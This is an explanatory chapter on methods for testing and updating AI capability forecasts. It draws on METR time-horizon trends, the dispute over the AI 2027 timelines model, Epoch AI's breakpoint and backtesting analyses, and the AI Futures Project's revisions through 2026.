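Other misses have no such explanation. Forecasters knew what the models of the day could do when they gave a 30% chance to a higher rating for biological and similar weapons. Many argued, probably correctly, that models would not invent truly new threats, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Forecasters also knew that the current figure for public concern was about 0.4%, and they expected it to more than quadruple. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention, which was its largest error in the August grading. The AI Futures Project now wonders whether the poll question was a poor measure, because AI seems far more prominent than it was a year ago.

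## Testing how much a forecast depends on its assumptions

Forecasters can't know in advance which of their inputs will turn out wrong, as Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress did, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to find which errors would change the forecast most.

### Four ways to vary assumptions

The month-long task is a convenient example because, if growth is exponential, its date depends only on the doubling time and the starting horizon. METR's three fit windows give doubling times of 89, 131 and 197 days. METR's chart gives a starting horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but METR says that such estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The table shows how many months after February 2026 AI would complete a month-long task.

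| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 12 hours | 11 | 16 | 25 |
| 6 hours | 14 | 21 | 31 |

The method that takes the least work is to change one assumption at a time. The forecaster chooses a central, a low and a high value for each assumption, then ranks the assumptions by how far each moves the result. In the middle row of the table, changing the doubling time moves the wait from 11 to 25 months, and in the middle column, changing the starting horizon moves it from 12 to 21. This method misses how assumptions interact. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which takes 131 days at the central pace but 197 at the slowest, so the most extreme results are in the corners of the table, which this method does not test.

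A forecaster can test changes to several assumptions at once by listing the defensible options for each and running every combination, which here gives results from 8 to 31 months. The work grows quickly, since ten assumptions with three options each make 59,049 combinations. The method also counts every combination equally, however plausible, so the share that leads to an early date is not the probability of an early date. Some combinations may not make sense. If METR has overestimated the horizons of recent models, today's true horizon is shorter and the true trend is slower, so a 6-hour starting horizon fits badly with an 89-day doubling time.

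A forecaster who wants probabilities can use Monte Carlo simulation, which requires a probability distribution for each assumption. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. If each range in the table has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the two inputs are independent, the middle 80% of the results run from about 10 to 26 months, because two extreme values rarely occur together. If a short horizon always came with a slow pace, the same interval would run from 8 to 31 months. The distributions and the links between them are often guesses, which people can forget when they see a smooth curve of results.

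The results of such a simulation also allow a forecaster to divide the spread among the assumptions:

share of assumption x = variance of the average result at each value of x / variance of all results

To find the numerator of this fraction, the forecaster holds x at one value, averages the results over everything else, and repeats this for the other values of x. If those averages differ a lot, x matters a lot. In the example, the doubling time accounts for about two-thirds of the variance and the starting horizon for most of the rest, while 3% comes from the two acting together. Splitting the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's productivity forecast and Aghion and Bunel's was a simpler version of this, with two forecasts instead of thousands. The shares depend on how wide a range the forecaster gave each assumption, so an assumption fixed at one value gets a share of zero even if it is important.

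### METR's test of its own statistics

In March 2026, METR tested how much its time horizons depended on its own analysis, having just found a mistake in the program that fitted its curves of success against task length. The program penalized steep curves, so all of them fell a little too gently as tasks got longer. For the most capable models, this overstated the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which the curve falls to 50% success. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

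METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Its usual logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail even those, and a few such failures are enough to make the fitted curve less steep. To show the effect, METR refitted the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

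METR compared the alternative methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and checking how well each method predicted the results on the omitted family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted them best. With that curve, the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours.

Estimates of task length are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length, and that researchers' guesses are usually within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR can't remove this noise, so it added more, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that the leading models' 50% horizons should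 be cut by roughly 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

METR also combined some of the changes. The figures below are for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Same slope and adjusted for noise | 7 hours 51 minutes |
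| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Only private tasks and adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Using the same slope lowers the horizon by 30% on its own, and adjusting for noise lowers it by 36%. Making both changes gives a horizon of 7.9 hours, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give about 5.3 hours. The combined effect is smaller probably because both changes correct the same fault, a curve that falls too gently.

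The lowest figure METR found by combining changes was just over 5 hours, which would delay the forecast date for the month-long task by about five months at a doubling time of 131 days. That figure is still just inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee gives for this model. METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis, since about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to over 20 hours. For example, when METR dropped the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. Almost all of the fall came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of these tasks.

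METR's changes mostly lowered recent 50% horizons, but ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts makes horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### Growth curves that fit the same data

A stable doubling time is of limited help if growth isn't exponential. An independent Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results for suite 1.1 fitted four growth curves: an ordinary exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. All four described the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon.

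One of METR's researchers objected that the older results, back to GPT-2, would probably show which curve fit best. The analyst then added those results, and all four curves still fit about equally well. METR had rejected a curve that levels off because it saw no slowdown, which is a reasonable basis for a default. But an S-curve that has not yet started to level off also shows no slowdown, so the choice of curve depends mainly on the forecaster's other reasons for expecting AI progress to slow or continue.

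The choice of curve also determines which of the other assumptions matter. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the first takes T, then n doublings take:

time = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

| Doublings to the target | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (the month-long task) | 3.8T | 3.3T |
| 10 | 10T | 6.5T |
| 20 | 20T | 8.8T |
| Unlimited | Never | 10T |

The two rules give almost the same forecast for a near target. When the target is distant, the starting value has little effect under the faster rule, and the forecast depends mainly on the rate at which doublings shorten. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, starting twenty doublings below the target instead of ten adds only 2.3T to the forecast (8.8T − 6.5T), compared with 10T under the exponential rule. The longest possible wait under the faster rule is T divided by the rate of shortening,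 which is 10T at 10% and 20T at 5%.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project used this rule in a timeline model published with *AI 2027*. The model forecast when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. The model started in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. It gave the 10% rule a weight of 40–45% and ordinary exponential growth most of the rest. Under the 10% rule, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

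In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. The model sampled many of its inputs at random but used fixed values for two important ones, the starting horizon and the 10%. Someone had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

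The formula explains most of this. One of the forecasters assumed that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. Ignoring the model's other adjustments, those doublings take 37 months. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead adds 36 doublings but only 8 months. Under exponential growth, the same 36 doublings would take over 13 years.

titotal's best argument is that the data gave no reason to choose this curve. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each, both faster than exponential, fitted METR's 11 points almost equally well. By 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached a few months. Even within the chosen family, the fixed 10% hid a wide range. With the same start and target, the wait is 51 months if doublings shorten by 5% and 28 months if they shorten by 15%.

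The AI Futures Project replied that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if companies can build AI that outperforms people at every task length, since such a system has no finite horizon. The forecasters also expect the change to begin well before AI reaches that level. Long projects depend heavily on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over to longer projects. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two, which depends more on specialised knowledge.

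They also rejected the nanosecond test, arguing that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under that approach, a modest reduction from 15 minutes to 7.5 would make the first doubling take 5 months and delay the superhuman coder by 5 months. If the first doubling stays at 4.5 months, as in titotal's version, the delay is only about 0.8 months.

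The right version depends on why the starting value changed. If AI really were less capable, the AI Futures Project's version would follow from its theory. But if METR had only measured today's horizon wrongly, the observed doubling time could stay the same, and titotal's version would apply. A sensitivity test is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster says what else changes with the assumption.

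The critique also exposed a bug. titotal ran the model backwards and found that, in 2022, AI would have made research slower than having no AI at all. In the model, AI sped up research 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between, the program used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06-fold. The forecasters had meant to average only the gains above 1, which were 0.1 and 7.5. Their geometric mean is 0.87, which gives a 1.87-fold speedup.

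Fixing this moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the project's own, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project still considers the approach better than unaided intuition, and has since put more weight on faster-than-exponential growth. But its argument provides little support for any particular rate of acceleration, and the forecast date depends on that rate.

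### Nvidia's revenue

The starting point and the target matter more when growth slows down. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asked when AI would automate all work that people can do remotely. He used the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia as a measure of AI's economic importance because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells to most of the industry.

The target is based on the wages of Americans in jobs that can be done from home, which total about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives roughly $30 trillion, which Erdil lowered to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year, and at that rate reaching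 $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

Erdil considered the linear forecast clearly too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, whereas under the *AI 2027* rule each takes less time. If the first doubling takes a year and the target is seven doublings away, reaching it takes 26 years. Erdil's own median was about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of full automation of remote work within ten.

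How much the choice of target matters depends on the growth rule. Using the unadjusted target of $30 trillion would add about seven months to the exponential forecast, between six and seven years to the middle path, and 125 years to the linear one. A forecaster who tested the target using only the exponential rule would conclude that the choice hardly matters.

Nvidia's revenue has since grown faster than the linear path. It was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Annualised, that is a rise of about $198 billion in a year, compared with $80 billion on the linear path. This is strong evidence against the linear rule, but a single year of doubling doesn't rule out a slowdown over the next six.

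### Substitution between tasks in GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates how investment in AI, automation and economic growth affect one another. Its results depend partly on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, represented by the parameter ρ. Lower values of ρ mean stronger bottlenecks, and the default is −0.65. Under the standard formula σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the default gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6, so tasks are slightly easier to substitute than in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which use 0.5.

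In the simplified formula behind the earlier bottleneck calculations, the assumption about how easily tasks can replace one another matters more as automation advances. If AI makes 30% of tasks free, output rises 1.4-fold when tasks can't replace one another at all and 2.5-fold at GATE's default. If AI makes 70% of tasks free, output rises 3.3-fold and 21-fold under the same two assumptions. A test at an early stage of automation would therefore greatly understate how much substitution matters later.

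Contrary to Epoch AI's expectations, strong bottlenecks usually didn't hold growth down in the full model. Even much lower values of ρ typically allowed a large acceleration in the first five simulated years. The researchers then added three other restraints: developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors faced a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers could not move from automated tasks to others. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

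These results are evidence against being very confident that bottlenecks will prevent fast growth, but they are much weaker evidence that fast growth is near. GATE's default forecast was 23% growth in 2027, which Epoch AI itself called extremely unlikely, and the model implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Even with the first two restraints, the optimal investment was about 15% of world output, far more than actual spending. So the model has an important flaw that the restraints don't correct. For instance, it has no explicit delay while firms adopt new technology and no robotics bottleneck for manual work. It also leaves out developments that could raise growth, including ordinary gains in TFP.

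### Assumptions that nobody thought to vary

All four methods test only the assumptions that someone has already listed. A list of uncertain inputs would not have included METR's penalty on steep curves, which was a setting in a program, or the *AI 2027* bug, which was one line of arithmetic. titotal found the bug by comparing the model's output with what had already happened, a check that doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular assumption first.

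An assumption can also stay the same in every variation because the data contain no alternative to it. Resampling METR's tasks, for example, doesn't add any of the messier work that Naam describes inside AI companies. If the gap he finds at OpenAI applied to the month-long task, it would delay the forecast date by nearly the full range of dates in the first table.

Survey forecasts also depend on how the questions are worded. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same definition of advanced AI can shift the dates experts give by 10 to 15 years. Varying the numbers in a model built on those answers would not reveal this effect. Sarma and colleagues recommend publishing sensitivity analyses and also having people independent of the forecasters challenge a model's central assumptions and compare its predictions with what happens.

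Forecasters can also use judgment to widen their final range. According to Infobae, METR did this when it allowed for an acceleration at Anthropic of between 1.3 and 3 times. Forecasters have to guess how much to add, because a calculation can't supply a range for something it leaves out.

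## Updating a trend-based forecast when new results arrive

Each new model adds a data point, which may reflect a change in the pace of progress or just noise. A forecaster who adjusts the trend after every surprise will often be fitting it to noise, but waiting for certainty may mean using an outdated trend for more than a year.

### Moving windows and fading weights

The simplest way to update is a moving fit window. The forecaster fits the trend to, say, the last two years of data and repeats the fit whenever a result arrives, dropping anything that has become too old. Suppose that the pace changes suddenly and that results arrive at a steady rate. The fitted slope then covers this much of the distance from the old pace to the new one:

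share of the change = 3f² − 2f³

Here f is the fraction of the window that falls after the change. With a two-year window, f is one quarter after six months, and the fitted slope has moved only 16% of the way from the old trend's slope to the new one's. A shorter window reacts sooner, but noise distorts its slope much more. The slope can also jump when an old result drops out of the window, even if the newest result lies exactly on the trend.

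Weights that fade with age avoid that jump, because old results lose their influence gradually:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

With a half-life of six months, a year-old result counts a quarter as much as a new one. The table compares a two-year window with a half-life of 4.6 months, which makes the slope as sensitive to noise as the window does.

| Time since the pace changed | Share of the change covered, two-year window | Share covered, fading weights |
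|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16% | 23% |
| 12 months | 50% | 54% |
| 18 months | 84% | 76% |
| 24 months | 100% | 88% |

Fading weights react to a change of pace slightly sooner than a fixed window does, but the old pace takes longer to drop out of the estimate completely. The difference is small, and the choice of half-life or window length matters much more. With either method, one unusually good result at the end of the series steepens the slope just as faster progress would.

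### Searching for a breakpoint

A forecaster can instead test directly whether and when the pace changed. In its analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted the trend to the 17 that scored higher than every earlier model. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a break, leaving out roughly the first and last tenth of the series. For each date, it fitted two straight lines that meet at that date, then chose the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

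The best date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast.

Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't justify using two. Epoch AI therefore compared the one-line and two-line models using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a model for each adjustable parameter. Lower values are better.

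| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines with a break | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts these differences into evidence ratios of 13.5 (AIC) and 5.7 (BIC) in favour of a break. With only 17 points, the usual small-sample correction to AIC would lower the 13.5 to about 4. Both measures also count the break date as one adjustable number, which may be too lenient when a program can search thousands of dates for the one where the scatter looks most like a bend. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the points, two lines scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC, so a break is likely but not certain.

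The date and size of the change in slope are even less certain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. But a projected arrival date depends only on the later slope, which has a narrower interval of 13 to 18 points a year. A target 20 points away is therefore 13 to 18 months off.

The date of a break in a trend is weak evidence of its cause. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, dates the start of METR's faster trend to February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. Epoch AI's search puts the METR break in October. The earlier date may arise because the two fitted lines have to meet. If reasoning models raised scores suddenly, the fit could only approximate the jump by bending before it happened. Ho and colleagues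 also note that their detection method assumes a single break, whereas real accelerations may be gradual.

A breakpoint search is slow to detect a change because it needs several results from after the break. A search that leaves out the last tenth of a four-year series also can't find a break in roughly the latest five months. But once forecasters accept that a break has occurred, they can switch to the new slope immediately, while a moving window keeps mixing the old and new slopes until the old data drop out.

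### Bayesian updating

In Bayesian updating, the forecaster combines an existing estimate with a new one and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. If both have normally distributed errors, the result is:

combined estimate = (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two estimates, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances (the squares of their standard errors).

Suppose, with invented errors, that data up to last year give a pace of 2 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.5. Newer data give 4 doublings a year with a standard error of 1. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so the old estimate has four times the weight of the new one:

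(2/0.25 + 4/1) / (1/0.25 + 1/1) = 12/5 = 2.4 doublings a year

The doubling time is 365/2.4, or 152 days. This calculation assumes that the true pace has stayed the same throughout, so that both sets of data measure one thing. If the pace may have shifted, the old data say less about the present, and the forecaster should increase the old variance. Adding 1 to it gives:

(2/1.25 + 4/1) / (1/1.25 + 1/1) = 5.6/1.8 = 3.1 doublings a year

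The doubling time is now 117 days, which shortens the wait for the month-long task, 3.8 doublings away from Claude Opus 4.6, from 19 months to just under 15. Both calculations use the same data and differ only in the forecaster's opinion about how much the pace of AI progress can change in a year.

The two sets of data must not overlap. A forecaster who combined METR's trend since 2019 with its trend since 2024 would count the recent models twice and become too confident. The standard errors must also be accurate, because a forecaster who understates the noise in the new results will overreact to them. If the standard error of the new estimate were really 2, the second calculation would give 2.5 doublings a year, or one every 147 days.

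If the forecaster adds some variance at every update, old data gradually lose influence, much as they do with fading weights. The advantage over fading weights, which depend only on age, is that a precise new result moves the estimate a lot and a noisy one hardly moves it.

New data can make a forecaster less certain. In the example, the standard error falls from 0.5 to 0.45 if the pace can't have changed, but rises to 0.75 if it may have. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecasts. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow, especially if progress was slower than expected, because the probability would then spread over many more years.

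### Testing a method on past dates

A forecaster still has to choose the length of the window, the half-life or the added variance. One way is to apply each option to the data available at an earlier date and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

The 17 record scores in Epoch AI's analysis are enough for a small test of two forecasting rules. One fits a line to every record so far, and the other only to records from the past 12 months. Both use the fitted slope to predict how far the record will rise over the next year.

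| Forecast made at the end of | Predicted gain, all records | Predicted gain, last 12 months | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 8.3 points | 19.8 points | 14.4 points |
| December 2024 | 9.3 points | 20.3 points | 11.7 points |

The long fit was too low both times, and the short fit was too high. A forecast halfway between them, roughly where Todd placed many of his in early 2025, would have missed by only 0.4 and 3.1 points. This is weak evidence for using the midpoint, because it's easy to find a rule that fits two known results, and the two forecast years overlap by five months.

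This test also does not meet its own condition, because Epoch AI calculated the scores at the end of 2025 and the ECI did not exist in 2024. A strict test would use the scores that a forecaster could have looked up on the day of the forecast, including any errors that testers corrected later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a larger test, with eight growth curves and four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors on later models, added one more observation to the fit, and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, it chose forecasts up to six months ahead as the main test.

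For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the results support an acceleration but don't establish its exact form. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not trained models for such conditions, or because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

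The winning method also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to put reasoning models in a separate group, since none had come out, and METR did not publish the measurements used in the test until January 2026. The results are a good reason to use separate lines now, but they overstate how accurate forecasts using them could have been at the time.

### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

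Forecasters usually revise by judgment, even when they have a model. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, updated his forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from around 25% to around 15%. For the start of 2033, he lowered it from 50% to 45%.

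By his figures, METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Although progress had sped up, he moved his dates later. At the start of the year, he had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by the time of this update, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Forecasters should update on the gap between a result and what they expected, so a result that beats the historical trend can still be disappointing.

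Greenblatt calculated that horizons would have to double every 96 days for AI to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He expected them to double about every 170 days and gave the faster pace a 25% chance. Even then, he thought full automation of research engineering would probably take more than another year. In a reply to a reader, he explained that the revision reflected all of 2025 and that GPT-5 had mainly prompted him to write it up.

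METR's later estimates of 89 to 110 days are much closer to the pace Greenblatt considered unlikely than to his central forecast. He has since moved back towards expecting faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says he was wrong to expect horizons on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. He now puts the figure at around 20 times.

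### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since publishing *AI 2027* and has usually explained why, so readers can separate the effect of new data from the effect of changes to the model or the question.

| Date | Revision | New data | Change in model or definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3–5 years later than in the *AI 2027* model | | New model, in which AI speeds up research less before full coding automation |
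| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Time horizons of three new models | METR's suite 1.1, and a lower requirement for an automated coder (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Staff surveys and company revenue | Two more ways to estimate the date; forecasts now assume no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo from about the end of 2028 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Several simple extrapolations alongside the model |

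According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the December 2025 change, the largest in the table, came in significant part from the new forecasting model. A reader who saw only the forecast dates might have concluded that AI progress had nearly stalled.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several causes for the April revision. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend and partly because METR's revised suite shows faster growth for the same models. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months at his new pace, from a total shift of around a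 year and a half. Its share of the shift is probably smaller than this suggests, because later doublings are quicker in his model.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method that they prefer to time horizons. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would then rise from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

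Kokotajlo found that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs for all three methods and already had a date in mind. The forecasters say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results.

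The same update changed what the forecasts assume. Previously, some of the forecasters had assumed that no government would slow AI down, while the project's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. From August, none of them allowed for a slowdown. A forecaster who had been allowing for one would therefore give an earlier date, even without any news about AI.

The milestones also changed. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, and defined it as one that works at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. An automated coder only has to be useful enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a further step, where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A chart that joined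 the dates for these milestones would show shifts even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

### The November forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for these forecasts.

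The figure for the AI-driven speed-up is derived from METR's two main estimates. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

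They updated the model in a roughly Bayesian way, keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because progress in the remaining futures was accelerating less steeply. Simpler extrapolations that didn't use the model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

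The filtered forecast may be unreliable for two reasons. The remaining futures come from the extremes of the model's assumptions, where the forecasters had least reason to check its behaviour. The model also gave the new result a probability of less than 4%, which is evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no strong conclusion, so any mistake may also affect the remaining futures.

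The result may also be less extreme than 1.7 suggests. If AI's share stays at 80%, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range for total acceleration (1.3) and about 2.1 at the high end (3), and the share is uncertain too. Filtering on a range would give more weight to slower futures than filtering on 1.7. An early date also requires the pace to last. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

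The report justifies earlier dates for anyone who had expected almost no acceleration by now, though how much earlier depends on what they had believed. Zvi made only minor changes because he had already expected something similar, and he argues that anyone who made a major change must have misjudged the situation before. That is too strong, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance should still happen one time in 25. But all three of the AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions were towards earlier dates. Three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the earlier revisions were too small.

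### Repeated surveys and prediction platforms

A median can also move because different people answered the question. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but in the survey a year later the date was 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, so new evidence probably explains much of the change, but the surveys did not have the same respondents.

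In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave a date of 2116 when asked instead about automating every occupation. The two wordings describe nearly the same ability, but their dates are 69 years apart, five times the 13-year revision. A small change in wording between surveys could therefore shift the forecast more than a real change of opinion would.

Median dates on Metaculus moved later during 2025, as Greenblatt's did. Metaculus gives newer predictions more weight, so its median can move when a few active users update. To isolate changes of mind, an analyst can compare forecasts only from people who answered the same question both times.

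Individual judgment is also noisy. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but when he checked his own numbers he found that he was close to Lifland on both milestones under discussion. He said his views "aren't that stable on reflection". When a forecaster's views are this unstable, a revision of a few months may contain no information.

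### What to record before the next result

Revisions are easier to judge if forecasters write down the forecast before they know the result. People tend to remember having expected what happened, and a dated forecast guards against that. The AI Futures Project found it useful to register its forecasts for 2025 and did so again with AI Digest for 2026. A good written forecast includes a number, a date and an interval. For example, Ho and colleagues extrapolated to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

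A forecast can already be out of date when it is published. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept the older date, partly because changing it would have been annoying. Forecasters should therefore record when they last reviewed each number.

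Forecasters should keep old versions available, along with their definitions and code. The original forecast for a superhuman coder is still online, so readers can tell that an automated coder is an easier milestone. A forecaster can also run the new data through the old model before changing anything else. Any change in the forecast at that stage comes from the data, and any further change comes from the new model or definition. If the order of these steps affects how much change is attributed to each, the results from both orders are worth publishing.

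Inputs need a review at each revision, even when the headline number hardly moves, because a forecast updated every quarter can still use inputs from the year before. In the August update, Halstead noted that the model's series for computing power and other inputs dated from the previous December, although he had since raised his expectations for spending on data centres.

It also helps to decide in advance which results would change the forecast. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. They asked respondents, for instance, how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. Answers given beforehand show how much respondents think such a result would matter and make the result harder to explain away later.

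A trend-based forecast can have a numerical trigger for review. In the Bayesian example with a possible shift, the pace is 3.1 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.75. If measurement error adds another 0.5, the 80% interval for the next year runs from about 2 to 4.3 doublings. The forecaster could commit to reviewing the whole model if the best time horizon grows less than fourfold or more than 19-fold that year. Even if the model were right, growth would fall outside this range one year in five, so such a result should lead the forecaster to review the forecast, not replace it.

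A trigger is most useful when a new result is expected soon. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic's McCandlish said that the company would release its own analysis of its pace within weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Before reading that analysis, anyone who had just moved their dates to 2027 could have written down how low Anthropic's figure would have to be for them to move the dates back.
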